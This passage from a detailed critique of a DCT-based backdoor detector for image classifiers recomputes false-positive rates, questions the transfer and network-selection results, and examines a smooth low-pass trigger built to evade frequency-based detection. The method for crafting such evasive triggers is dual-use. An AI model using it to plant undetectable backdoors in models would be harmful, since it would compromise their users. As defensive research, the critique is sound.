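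On PubFig, the BadNets result implies an FPR of 1.5% and four other triggers imply 1.4%, but GAN-Tri implies 12.1%. These rates can't all be right if the six tests used the same linear model and clean faces. The accuracy for GAN-Tri, 93.96%, is also identical to the accuracy for two of the GTSRB triggers, which a copying error would explain. Or the researchers may have used different clean faces for this test, perhaps because they needed portraits suitable for adding a smile. In that case the 100% detection rate is less impressive, because it comes with many more false alarms.

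Papers often leave out this kind of information. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed don't discuss what a defence does when there is no attack. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures to at least some extent.

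### When few images are poisoned

Half of the images in these tests carry a trigger, but in a real training set the share may be 1%. In a set of 50,000 images, that would be 500 poisoned ones. A detector that catches 98% of them, which is close to the average on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, would find 490 and miss 10.

| | FPR as on CIFAR-10 (2.3%) | FPR as on GTSRB (12.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged | 490 | 490 |
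| Clean images flagged | about 1,140 | about 5,990 |
| Precision | 30% | 8% |

Seven in ten flagged images are clean at the lower FPR, and more than nine in ten are clean at the higher one. To reach 90% precision, the detector could flag only about 54 of the 49,500 clean images, an FPR of 0.11%. At the 10% poison rate that Zeng and colleagues used to train backdoored models, precision would rise to 83% at the lower FPR and 47% at the higher one. Arp and colleagues use the term "base rate fallacy" for judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are.

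How much low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who deletes them keeps about 48,370 images at the lower FPR, of which 10 are poisoned. The poison rate falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the defender loses 2.3% of the clean data, which would often be a worthwhile trade-off. At the higher FPR, the remaining poison rate is also about 0.02%, but the defender loses almost 6,000 clean images. These losses may not be random, either. If the clean images that the detector flags are mostly ones with a lot of fine detail, the model will train on fewer such images and may handle them less well.

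False positives are harder to accept when the detector screens images for a model already in use, the application Zeng and colleagues emphasize. It would reject about 230 of every 10,000 clean images at the lower false-positive rate and about 1,210 at the higher one. A driver-assistance system that discarded one in eight clean images of traffic signs would be of little use, even if it resisted backdoors well.

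A stricter threshold could help. By default, the detector flags an image when "backdoored" gets the higher score. This rule suits a dataset in which half of the images are poisoned, because half of the detector's training images were altered. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a defender who expected 1% of images to be poisoned would make the fewest errors by flagging only those with a "backdoored" score above 99%. The many detection rates near 100% suggest that a stricter threshold may be workable, but Zeng and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so it isn't clear how many triggered images a stricter one would miss.

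### The same task with raw pixels

For comparison, the researchers also trained detectors on the images without applying the DCT. The table gives their detection rates in per cent. The last row gives the FPR, calculated as above.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.38 | 17.42 | 72.27 |
| Troj-WM | 72.19 | 31.51 | 72.40 |
| Troj-SQ | 12.59 | 16.92 | 82.01 |
| Nature | 10.24 | 18.15 | 87.90 |
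| Blend | 30.90 | 69.91 | 91.80 |
| ℓ₂ inv | 56.46 | 84.65 | – |
| ℓ₀ inv | 0.00 | 16.57 | – |
| GAN-Tri | – | – | 68.30 |
| Implied FPR | 1.9 | 5.6 to 19.8 | 66 to 68 |

On CIFAR-10, the pixel detector flagged 1.38% of images with the white square and 1.9% of clean images, so it did slightly worse than chance against this trigger. The PubFig detection rates are less impressive when compared with the FPR, because that detector flagged about two thirds of all clean faces. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates to more false positives. On GTSRB, the implied FPR changes from trigger to trigger, which shouldn't happen with one detector and one set of clean images, so those results are less reliable than the others.

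The DCT is reversible, so the pixels contain exactly the same information as the coefficients, and a sufficiently flexible classifier could compute the DCT itself. The gap must therefore come from how a classifier learns from a limited set of examples.

Part of the explanation is probably that the stand-ins and the real triggers look more alike after the transform. As pixels, a white rectangle, a shadow and a Hello Kitty picture have little in common, so a network can learn to recognize the five manipulations by their appearance, which doesn't help against a new pattern. In the DCT grid, most of the stand-ins and triggers add energy in the same region, where clean images have very little, so a rule learned from rectangles can also work for watermarks. Position also matters, because in a picture it only indicates where the trigger is, while in a DCT grid it corresponds to frequency, which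 lets the final layer give high frequencies their own weights.

The deepfake study that inspired the detector supports this account, though indirectly. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank and colleagues trained small CNNs to identify which of four generators, if any, had produced an image. Accuracy with pixels was 98.95% for bedrooms and 97.80% for faces. With the DCT, it was 99.64% and 99.07%, about one percentage point higher. Their test images came from the same generators as their training images, whereas Zeng and colleagues tested on triggers that the detector had never encountered. The transform thus helped much more when the test images differed from the training data. Zeng and colleagues don't report a more direct check, which would be to test the pixel detector on fresh examples of the five manipulations. If it did well on those, its failure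 on unseen triggers would be one of generalization.

The DCT also reduces the number of examples that a network needs. When Frank and colleagues repeated the bedroom experiment with a fifth of the training data, the pixel network's accuracy fell by 13 points and the DCT network's by half a point.

Whether the DCT helps also depends on the training algorithm. The DCT is an orthogonal transform, meaning that, like a rotation, it preserves lengths and angles. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, showed that applying such a transform to all training and test images doesn't change the predictions of certain networks, apart from differences due to the random starting weights. The result holds for fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer, when they are trained by ordinary gradient descent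 from normally distributed starting weights. The DCT would therefore not help such a network.

This result doesn't hold for convolutional networks or for Adam, the popular training algorithm that Zeng and colleagues used for both of their detectors. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so it would hardly adjust the weights for high-frequency coefficients, which are tiny in most images. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent steps for that weight, so these weights can change as fast as the others. When the inputs are pixels, no single weight corresponds to the high frequencies, so Adam can't compensate for their small size in this way.

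It is still unclear why the linear PubFig detector worked so much better on DCT coefficients than on pixels. The DCT version detected every watermarked face with an FPR of 1.4%, while the pixel version detected 72% with an FPR of 67%. But a weighted sum of DCT coefficients is also a weighted sum of pixels with different weights, so every linear detector for coefficients has an exact equivalent for pixels. This means that an equally good pixel detector existed, but training did not find it.

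Frank and colleagues found a similar gap with a linear classifier, which distinguished generated from real faces with 75.78% accuracy using pixels and 100% using the DCT. But they first took the logarithm of the coefficients and standardized them. Because the logarithm is not a linear operation, it lets a linear classifier do things it can't do with pixels, such as respond to the size of a coefficient regardless of its sign. Zeng and colleagues mention no such step, so either the choice of training algorithm accounts for the whole difference, or their detector depends on some rescaling that the paper doesn't describe. Anyone reproducing the PubFig results would need to know which.

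### How the researchers chose the network

Zeng and colleagues compared eight classifiers, from a linear model to the six-layer CNN, on the DCT of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the two hardest triggers and an easy one. The FPR is calculated from their figures.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | BadNets detected | ℓ₀ inv detected | Troj-WM detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
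| Linear | 83.35 | 28.41 | 50.00 | 100 | 20.7 |
| One hidden layer of 128 units | 88.23 | 21.89 | 23.50 | 99.99 | 12.3 |
| 3-layer CNN, up to 32 filters | 95.55 | 72.85 | 47.03 | 99.99 | 5.6 |
| 3-layer CNN, up to 64 filters | 97.15 | 71.72 | 14.61 | 99.99 | 3.2 |
| 3-layer CNN, up to 128 filters | 98.36 | 75.44 | 97.80 | 99.99 | 2.9 |
| 4-layer CNN, up to 128 filters | 98.44 | 78.18 | 93.43 | 99.97 | 2.9 |
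| 5-layer CNN, up to 128 filters | 98.58 | 77.33 | 82.56 | 99.97 | 2.8 |
| 6-layer CNN, up to 128 filters | 98.64 | 90.50 | 100 | 99.99 | 2.3 |

Watermarks are so conspicuous in the DCT that even the linear model detects every watermarked image. It detects only 28% of images with the white square, not much more than the 21% of clean images it flags by mistake.

Detection of the ℓ₀ trigger falls from 97.80% to 82.56% as the CNN grows from three layers to five, then rises to 100% with six. Random selection of test images can't explain these changes, because with 10,000 images the standard error of a rate near 83% is only about 0.4 points. The cause may be the network's depth or large variation between training runs of the same network. Repeating each run several times would settle the question, but the paper gives only one result per network.

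Training accuracy barely reflects these differences. It rises by only 0.06 points from the five-layer to the six-layer network, while detection rises by 17 points for the ℓ₀ trigger and 13 for BadNets. A defender without real triggers can measure only training accuracy, which here also favours the six-layer network, but by so little that the defender might well have chosen a smaller, simpler one.

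Zeng and colleagues chose the detector's network using the same triggers on which they reported its performance, though those triggers were absent from the training data. They looked for the simplest network that scored more than 90%, their standard for satisfactory results, against all the attacks in the comparison, and only the six-layer CNN did.

Arp and colleagues call this biased parameter selection, a special case of letting test data influence a system's design. They recommend making such choices with separate validation data, which here would have meant choosing the network with some triggers and testing it on others. The choice of manipulations raises a similar concern, because the researchers selected them after analyzing how the test triggers cause artifacts.

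Using the five-layer network's results for the six CIFAR-10 triggers in the comparison, and leaving the other 14 results unchanged, would lower the mean detection rate moderately, from 98.5% to 97.0%. The choice of network matters more for what a defender should expect from a new trigger. Networks that seemed equally good in training detected between 83% and 100% of images with one particular trigger, and the six-layer network might not do as well on the next one. The 98.5% is best read as the method's mean detection rate on these triggers after the researchers had adjusted it to them.

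Some results are less exposed to this problem. The comparison didn't include Blend, so its 96.30% result on CIFAR-10 may not have influenced the choice. The GTSRB tests used the same triggers but different images. For PubFig, the researchers kept the linear model and saw no need to compare it with larger ones because it already worked well.

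## Tests on other datasets and image sizes

In the tests described so far, each detector's training and test images came from the same collection. A defender may not have a large clean set of the right kind, so Zeng and colleagues also tested their detectors on collections not used in training.

### From CIFAR-10 to German traffic signs

The researchers first took the detector they had trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and ran it on GTSRB. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 100 clean images from the GTSRB test set and 100 versions of them altered with the usual random manipulations. They kept these 200 images out of the tests.

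All figures in the table are percentages. The implied FPRs follow from the other two figures, assuming that half of the test images carry a trigger.

| Trigger | Detected | Accuracy | Implied FPR | Detected, tuned | Accuracy, tuned | Implied FPR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.61 | 68.23 | 63.2 | 95.95 | 89.44 | 17.1 |
| Troj-WM | 99.99 | 68.42 | 63.2 | 100 | 91.47 | 17.1 |
| Troj-SQ | 99.96 | 68.40 | 63.2 | 99.95 | 91.44 | 17.1 |
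| Nature | 98.75 | 67.79 | 63.2 | 97.08 | 94.03 | 9.0 |
| Blend | 96.18 | 66.51 | 63.2 | 45.67 | 64.49 | 16.7 |
| ℓ₂ inv | 99.95 | 68.40 | 63.2 | 99.97 | 91.45 | 17.1 |
| ℓ₀ inv | 99.98 | 68.41 | 63.2 | 99.99 | 91.46 | 17.1 |

The figures support the assumption that the test is balanced. Between Troj-WM and Blend, the untuned detection rate falls by 3.81 points and accuracy falls by 1.91, about half as much, which is the expected result if half of the images carry a trigger.

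Before tuning, the detector caught at least 96% of the images with each trigger, but it also flagged 63% of clean traffic signs. A defender who deleted every flagged image would therefore lose most of the clean data. The detector caught more white squares than the one trained on GTSRB, but its false positive rate was about five times as high.

Fine-tuning lowered the FPR to about 17%, a large improvement from just 100 clean images. The accuracy printed for Nature, 94.03%, may be a mistake, because an FPR of 17.1% would make it 90.0%.

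The tuned results may also be slightly optimistic. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made GTSRB from video taken on German roads, with 30 frames of each physical sign (*Man vs. Computer*). The 12,630 test images show about 421 signs. A tuning set of 100 images picked at random would cover roughly 90 of them, and about a fifth of the remaining test images would show one of those same signs. Images from a new stretch of road would be a harder test.

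### Chinese traffic signs

The researchers ran three detectors on TSRD, the Chinese collection: the one trained on GTSRB, the one trained on CIFAR-10, and a third trained on both datasets. They again tested each detector before and after tuning it on 200 images, this time made from 100 clean TSRD images. The table gives detection rates, with accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Trigger | GTSRB | GTSRB, tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, tuned | Combined | Combined, tuned |
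|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.83 (57.99) | 87.10 (77.01) | 98.01 (61.17) | 89.83 (82.53) | 89.88 (64.28) | 89.80 (80.28) |
| Troj-WM | 100 (64.57) | 100 (83.46) | 100 (62.16) | 98.97 (87.10) | 100 (69.34) | 99.80 (85.28) |
| Troj-SQ | 100 (64.57) | 100 (83.46) | 99.95 (62.16) | 99.93 (87.58) | 100 (69.34) | 99.95 (85.36) |
| Nature | 91.03 (60.09) | 99.29 (83.11) | 94.28 (59.30) | 83.98 (79.61) | 90.66 (64.67) | 95.82 (83.29) |
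| Blend | 88.94 (59.04) | 98.92 (82.92) | 86.41 (55.37) | 92.01 (83.62) | 89.68 (64.18) | 98.45 (84.61) |
| Implied FPR | 70.9 | 33.1 | 75.7 | 24.8 | 61.3 | 29.2 |

Within each column, the FPRs implied by the results for the five triggers agree to within 0.1 points. Even after tuning, the detectors flagged between a quarter and a third of clean signs, though Zeng and colleagues call the tuned results satisfying and their accuracy acceptable.

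The researchers also write that the CIFAR-10 detector was more accurate on TSRD than the GTSRB detector in most cases, which they attribute to its larger training set. The CIFAR-10 detector was more accurate only for BadNets before tuning, but for every trigger except Nature afterward.

They take the results from the combined training set as confirmation that the size of the training set matters. Before tuning, the combined detector was the most accurate, averaging 66.4% over the five triggers, compared with 61.3% for the GTSRB detector and 60.0% for the CIFAR-10 detector. After tuning, it averaged 83.8%, slightly less than the CIFAR-10 detector's 84.1%. Combining the datasets also made the training images more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

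### The failure on Blend

Fine-tuning on GTSRB cut the detection rate for Blend from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened mainly because CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are so different. As evidence, they note that both tuned detectors did better against Blend on TSRD, where they believe the training and test images were more alike.

That is plausible for the detector trained on German signs, but the tests don't establish it. The researchers didn't measure how similar any two datasets were, and there is no obvious reason for CIFAR-10 to resemble Chinese traffic signs more than German ones. The untuned CIFAR-10 detector flagged more clean images on TSRD than on GTSRB, which suggests a worse match. If a poor match caused the failure, tuning should have hurt detection of Blend on TSRD too, but it raised the rate there from 86.41% to 92.01%.

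The drop could also be due to chance. If the five manipulations were equally common among the 100 altered images, only about 20 were blends, and the result could depend heavily on which images the researchers picked. Repeating the tuning with several random sets of 100 images would show whether the drop is typical. Until someone does this, tuning is risky, because a defender without examples of the real trigger would see false positives fall but would not know if detection had fallen too.

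### Image width

Zeng and colleagues tested how well a linear model could separate clean from triggered images of PubFig faces at ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels. They measured accuracy and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Larger images were easier to separate, and the results were satisfactory above a width of about 160 pixels.

They attribute this to larger images having more coefficients for high frequencies, which represent the artifacts in more detail. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many coefficients as a 32×32 one.

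This is reasonable, but the linear model also becomes more flexible as the images grow, because it has one weight per coefficient for each class. If the researchers used 22,140 training images at every width, a model with three colour channels has more inputs than training images once the width exceeds 85 pixels.

Resizing also changes the clean images. A large portrait has little energy at the highest frequencies, so a sharp-edged trigger stands out there. Reducing the portrait to 32 pixels shrinks the eyes and mouth to a few pixels each and moves them towards the high frequencies. The experiment used a single collection and didn't separate these effects, and the six-layer network worked well at 32 pixels, so 160 pixels isn't a general limit.

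### Why clean images differ between collections

The normal amount of high-frequency content in a dataset depends on how its images were taken and processed. Stallkamp and colleagues, for example, recorded all of GTSRB with one model of camera, whose sensor measures only one colour at each pixel. Software then estimated the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Distant signs appear at low resolution, and nearby ones are prone to motion blur.

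The traffic sign images in GTSRB range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page. The detector for small images takes 32 × 32 pixel inputs, so its users have to enlarge the smallest images to about twice their width and shrink the largest to about an eighth.

Even slight smoothing has a strong effect on the part of the spectrum that the detector relies on. Suppose that a blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It multiplies the amplitude at frequency ω by

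$$\frac{1+\cos\omega}{2},$$

with ω running from 0 to π as before. The slowest variation is unchanged, variation at half the maximum frequency keeps half its amplitude, and the fastest disappears. Enlarging an image by interpolation has a similar effect.

Compression can both remove and add high frequencies. JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and stores rapid changes in pixel values within each block coarsely, which removes fine detail but can leave visible borders between blocks. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a classifier meant to recognize AI-generated images learned to rely entirely on JPEG artifacts. The study also reports that resizing and added noise create high-frequency artifacts.

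The subject of the pictures also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the transfer results. The GTSRB detector flagged 12% of clean German traffic signs and 71% of clean Chinese ones. On the Chinese signs, its false positive rate was only about five points lower than the rate for the detector trained on animals and vehicles. Zeng and colleagues didn't investigate which differences between the collections caused the false positives.

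Large photo collections also differ at high frequencies. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network to identify which of three web datasets an image came from. (The first author is a different Zeng.) The network was right 79.2% of the time with only the high frequencies of greyscale images, compared with 82.0% for the original images and 33.3% for guessing. Some of this accuracy is due to subject matter, because high frequencies preserve the outlines of objects.

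An image's subject is hard to separate from its processing because the two are related. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million web images with camera data and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They also showed that image classifiers pick up faint traces of compression, resizing and camera type. When they linked JPEG settings to image classes in the training data, the network also became better at recognizing resizing and camera make. A detector trained on one collection could similarly learn the traces of that collection's typical processing as part of what "clean" looks like.

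### Moving the threshold

A detector can fail on a new dataset in two ways. All its scores can shift in the same direction, so triggered images still rank above clean ones but the old threshold no longer separates them well. Or the scores of triggered and clean images can overlap more, so that no threshold works well. Recent research on detecting AI-generated images, a closely related task, includes examples of both.

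Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) measured in *BIAS-ID* how processing an image changes a detector's score, which runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated". In a demonstration, they trained one detector on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones. Compressing new images lowered its scores by an average of 0.49 for real images and 0.57 for generated ones. JPEG compression also lowered the scores of AIDE and SPAI, two published detectors that use frequency information. SPAI gave higher scores to enlarged images and lower scores to shrunken ones.

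A detector can rank images well and still miss most generated images at its default threshold. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) report a detector that had an AUROC of about 0.92 on images from one generator but caught only 35% of them at its default threshold. In the same study, processing the images also worsened the ranking. After training on the study's own data, SPAI had an AUROC of 0.937 on unprocessed test images and 0.688 on images that had gone through random chains of blurring, compression and other changes.

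Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, tested how much detectors improve on a new source of images when only the threshold is changed, using 100 labelled images from that source. One of their detectors was the DCT method of Frank and colleagues, trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 81.7% on images from Midjourney and from 54.9% to 75.3% on those from GLIDE. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for two other generators, ADM and VQDM, so the detector's scores evidently did not separate their images from real ones.

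The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because Yang and colleagues assume that real images stay roughly the same while the generated ones change. Zeng and colleagues' transfer tests changed the clean images and kept the same trigger types. A white square or watermark may also survive processing better than the faint traces of an image generator.

The results on GTSRB suggest that the artifacts of most triggers transfer. After tuning, every watermarked sign scored above the threshold and 82.9% of clean signs scored below it. The watermarked sign therefore scored higher in at least 82.9% of all pairs of a watermarked and a clean sign, so the AUROC was at least 0.829. For the untuned detector, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.37, because so many clean signs scored above the threshold. The paper doesn't report the untuned detector's actual AUROC, which could be anywhere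 from 0.37 to almost 1.

On TSRD, fine-tuning cut the GTSRB detector's FPR from 70.9% to 33.1% and raised its detection rate for Nature from 91% to 99%. The original threshold clearly didn't transfer between datasets, but a stricter threshold alone could not have raised the detection rate, so fine-tuning must also have improved how the detector ranks images.

A simpler remedy, which Zeng and colleagues didn't test, would be to keep the detector and set a new threshold using only clean images. A defender could score *n* clean images and flag only suspect images that score higher than all of them. If the clean images come from the same source as the suspect images, the expected FPR is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1% for 100 images, though with an unlucky sample it could be around 3%. To reach the 0.11% FPR calculated earlier for 90% precision at a poison rate of 1%, the defender would need about 900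 clean images.

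## Tests with smooth, low-pass filtered triggers

The attackers who designed the triggers tested so far had no reason to avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked whether a trigger could work without them. If a backdoor needs abrupt pixel changes, attackers can't easily evade the DCT detector. But the high-frequency artifacts could also be a by-product of how people made triggers before 2021, in which case an attacker who knew about the detector could remove them. The researchers designed a smooth trigger, which has almost no high-frequency content, and tested their detector against it.

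### An optimization problem with two levels

The trigger has to be smooth, and a model trained on it has to learn the backdoor. The second requirement is awkward because the model is trained only after the attacker has chosen the trigger and poisoned the data.

Zeng and colleagues express this as a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one minimization contains another. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

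$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(x_i+\delta,\,t;\,\theta_\delta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta),\qquad 0\le x_i+\delta\le 1,$$

where the model's weights θ_δ are themselves the solution of

$$\theta_\delta=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{j\in P}L(x_j+\delta,\,t;\theta)\Big].$$

Here δ is the trigger, *x*ᵢ is an image with the correct label *y*ᵢ, and *t* is the target label. The loss *L* is small when the model gives the desired label and large when it doesn't.

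The second formula describes the victim's training. Its first sum is small if the model labels clean images correctly, and its second is small if the model assigns the target label to the set *P* of poisoned images. The first formula describes the attacker's choice. Its sum is small if the trained model assigns the target label to triggered images, and the condition beside it keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1).

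The term Ω(δ) measures the trigger's roughness, and λ sets how much roughness counts against the attack's success. The measure comes from Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, who studied smooth adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that make an ordinary, untampered model misclassify it. With a low-pass filter *g*, roughness is

$$\Omega(\delta)=\lVert\delta-g*\delta\rVert_2^2,$$

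where *g* ∗ δ is the filtered pattern. Subtracting it leaves only the part that the filter removes, and Ω is the energy of that part.

The earlier example of an eight-pixel row included a single bright pixel and a slow cosine, two changes with the same energy of 0.25. Suppose the filter is a blur that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, with mirrored pixels beyond the ends of the row. The bright pixel then has a roughness of 0.094 and the cosine only 0.0004.

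### Why the problem can only be approximated

Evaluating each candidate trigger exactly would require training a complete model on data that contains it, and a search may need thousands of candidates. The problem is also non-convex when the classifier is a neural network, so a search can settle on a trigger that is better than all similar ones but far from the best. An attacker who only supplies data also does not know which network the victim will train.

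Zeng and colleagues avoided solving the inner problem by using a fixed model they had trained on clean data. They searched for a single smooth pattern that would push this model towards the same label for many different images. They then poisoned a training set with the pattern and trained a new model on it to test whether the backdoor worked.

They also replaced the roughness penalty with a stricter rule, passing each change through the low-pass filter before adding it to the trigger. Searching without constraints until the trigger was smooth enough didn't work, because the network's gradients kept producing isolated spikes.

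Filtering makes the search less efficient. Dabouei and colleagues note that gradients have a high-frequency structure, so a smooth pattern can match them only roughly. For a linear classifier, the most effective change of a given energy is proportional to the gradient. If an ideal filter keeps a share *q* of the gradient's energy, the filtered change needs 1/√*q* times the amplitude to have the same effect as the unfiltered one, or five times the amplitude if 4% of the energy is left.

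The shortcut also restricts the choice of label. Patterns that mislead a clean model on many images tend to make it predict one of a few dominant labels, and the researchers used the dominant label as the target. Their results therefore show that a smooth trigger works for that label, but not that it would work equally well for any label an attacker chose.

### How well the attack worked

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images. For comparison, they made simple smooth triggers by applying the low-pass filter to random patches and natural pictures. The figures in the table are percentages, and those for the filtered patterns are averages over five triggers.

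| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, optimized smooth trigger | 85.50 | 84.54 | 97.25 |
| CIFAR-10, filtered ordinary patterns | 85.50 | 76.29 | 75.54 |
| GTSRB, optimized smooth trigger | 97.45 | 97.42 | 97.86 |

A backdoor doesn't need strong high-frequency artifacts. The optimized trigger reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB. It was so faint that the researchers multiplied it by five to make it visible in their illustrations.

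The model also learned the backdoor unusually quickly. On CIFAR-10, the ASR reached about 95% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while training accuracy was still below 30%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the trigger contains features that networks learn easily.

Part of this success may not depend on the poisoned data. The search was for a pattern that misleads a clean model, and such patterns often work on other models too. Dabouei and colleagues found that smoothness makes adversarial perturbations transfer better between networks. A useful control would be to test a separately trained clean model on images with the trigger added, but the paper doesn't report this. If that model also assigned the target label to many of them, the 97.25% would reflect both the backdoor and an ordinary adversarial attack. A defender who removed the poisoned samples from the training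 set would then stop only the backdoor.

### Why filtering alone is weaker

An ordinary trigger is easy to learn largely because of its high frequencies. To see why, suppose that the DCT coefficients of clean images vary independently and follow normal distributions, with variance *S*ₖ for coefficient *k*. If a trigger adds *T*ₖ to each coefficient, the best linear rule for telling triggered images from clean ones separates the two groups by *d* standard deviations, where

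$$d^2=\sum_k\frac{T_k^2}{S_k}.$$

The power of natural images falls with frequency *f* roughly as 1/*f*², so the same amount of trigger energy is 64 times larger relative to the image's own power at eight times the frequency. A low-pass filter therefore removes the part of the trigger that stands out most. The soft patch that remains resembles shading or an out-of-focus background, both common in clean images. The high frequencies that make an ordinary trigger detectable thus also help a model learn it.

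The optimized trigger compensates by using patterns that the network already associates with the target label, which a randomly chosen smooth pattern is unlikely to do. If a filter lets through 64 independent patterns, a random mixture of them has on average 1/64 of its energy in the most effective direction. Its effect on a linear clean model is then typically about an eighth that of the best smooth pattern with the same energy.

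This could also explain why clean accuracy fell by about nine points. When a model can't reliably distinguish the trigger from natural shading, the poisoned samples act like mislabelled pictures in training, and the model may start assigning the target label to clean images with similar shading. Zeng and colleagues also found that models took longer to converge with the filtered patterns, so some of the loss could come from incomplete training.

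The paper doesn't say whether the filtered patterns were as strong as the optimized trigger. It also gives only averages, so one of the five may have worked much better than the rest. The researchers mention a similar result on GTSRB, but their appendix gives figures only for the optimized trigger.

### Detection before and after retraining

The standard detector, trained only on the five random manipulations, did much worse on the GTSRB smooth trigger than on ordinary triggers. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned it on images with the smooth trigger. The table gives all results except the F1 score as percentages. The FPR can be calculated from the detection rate and the F1 score if half of the test images were clean.

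| GTSRB detector | Detection rate | F1 score | Implied FPR | ASR after screening test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.31 | 0.664 | 11.3 | 40.97 |
| Fine-tuned on the smooth trigger | 85.53 | 0.863 | 12.7 | 13.27 |

Without screening, the attack success rate was 97.86%. Fine-tuning raised the detection rate by 30 points and the false positive rate by only about one, so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging more images of every kind.

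The ASR of 40.97% is slightly lower than the detection rate allows. A detector that flags 55.31% of triggered images can lower the ASR by at most 55.31 points, to 42.55%. The researchers may have measured the two rates on different images.

Even the standard detector flagged triggered images about five times as often as clean ones, so the smooth trigger must leave some trace. Zeng and colleagues write that neither the trigger nor the triggered images contain any high-frequency components, but their evidence is a heatmap of averages, which can hide differences that a classifier detects. The trace may come from the way they keep pixels within the valid range, which is to rescale the whole image instead of cutting off extreme values. Rescaling creates no new frequencies, but it changes the image's contrast, including that of its fine detail.

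For CIFAR-10, the paper gives no detection rate before retraining. After fine-tuning, the detector had an accuracy of 82.49% on the smooth trigger, and screening test images reduced the ASR from 97.25% to 19.72%. To lower the ASR by that much, the detector must have flagged at least 77.5% of triggered images. It can't have flagged more than 80.3%, because 19.7% got through and succeeded. On a balanced test, an accuracy of 82.49% then implies an FPR of about 13% to 15%. The GTSRB mismatch suggests that this estimate could be off by a few points, but the standard detector's FPR on CIFAR-10 was only 2.3%. The fine-tuned detector therefore seems to produce roughly six times as many false positives.

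Removing suspected images from the training set as well lowered the ASR only slightly, from 19.72% to 18.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.27% to 13.03% on GTSRB. This comparison assumes that the lower figures combine both kinds of screening, as the paper's wording suggests. If the detector misses about a fifth of the poisoned images, about 1,000 of the original 5,000 remain in the CIFAR-10 training set. These were apparently enough for the model to learn the backdoor, unless the trigger also partly works on clean models.

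The detector's ability to detect new triggers depended heavily on which trigger it was fine-tuned on. When the researchers fine-tuned it on one of the simple filtered patterns, it detected that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on the other filtered patterns and on the optimized trigger. When they fine-tuned it on the optimized trigger, which is more effective than the filtered patterns, it detected an average of 89.37% of images with filtered patterns it had not trained on.

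The 82.49% and 85.53% are for the same smooth triggers that the researchers used to fine-tune the detector. The test therefore relied on prior knowledge of the attack and doesn't show how well the detector would detect a new optimized trigger. An attacker could make one by running the search again with a different clean model or filter. A more demanding test would be to train the detector on several optimized triggers and evaluate it on others that were not in its training data.

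### The "support vector" explanation

Zeng and colleagues explain the detector's success on unseen filtered patterns with an idea from support vector machines. These classifiers draw a boundary between two groups, and only the examples nearest to it, called support vectors, determine its position. If images with the optimized trigger are the backdoored images most similar to clean ones, a boundary that separates them from clean images might also put images with weaker filtered triggers on the correct side.

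To test this, the researchers measured distances in the detector's internal representation of the images. They chose a clean image to represent the clean group and computed its average distance to the images with each filtered trigger. Images with the optimized trigger were the closest, at an average distance of 4.3589.

This is consistent with the explanation, but distance alone can't establish it, because direction matters too. Suppose clean images lie at (0, 0) and images with the optimized trigger at (1, 0), with the boundary a vertical line halfway between them. Images with another trigger would be on the backdoored side if they were at (3, 1), as the explanation predicts, but on the clean side if they were at (0, 3), even though they would then be three times as far from the clean images as those with the optimized trigger. The detector's last layer also draws a straight boundary, but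 in many more dimensions, so a trigger could differ in many more directions.

The measurement is also weak evidence. The paper reports only the smallest distance, not the distances for the other triggers or how much individual images vary. If the comparison covered the optimized trigger and the five filtered patterns from the attack test, the optimized trigger would be closest by chance one time in six. The clean image used as the reference point may also be unrepresentative. The researchers chose the one nearest to the weights for the "clean" label, but those weights give the direction in which the clean score rises, which may not be where most clean images lie.

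The detector's higher detection rate for unseen triggers may be partly due to a greater tendency to flag any image, since it also flags 13% to 15% of clean images. A better test would be to fine-tune a separate copy of the detector on each trigger, adjust all the copies to the same FPR, and see whether triggers closer to the clean images lead to better generalization. The failed attempt with one filtered pattern provides only one data point for this comparison.

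### A detector that ranked models the wrong way round

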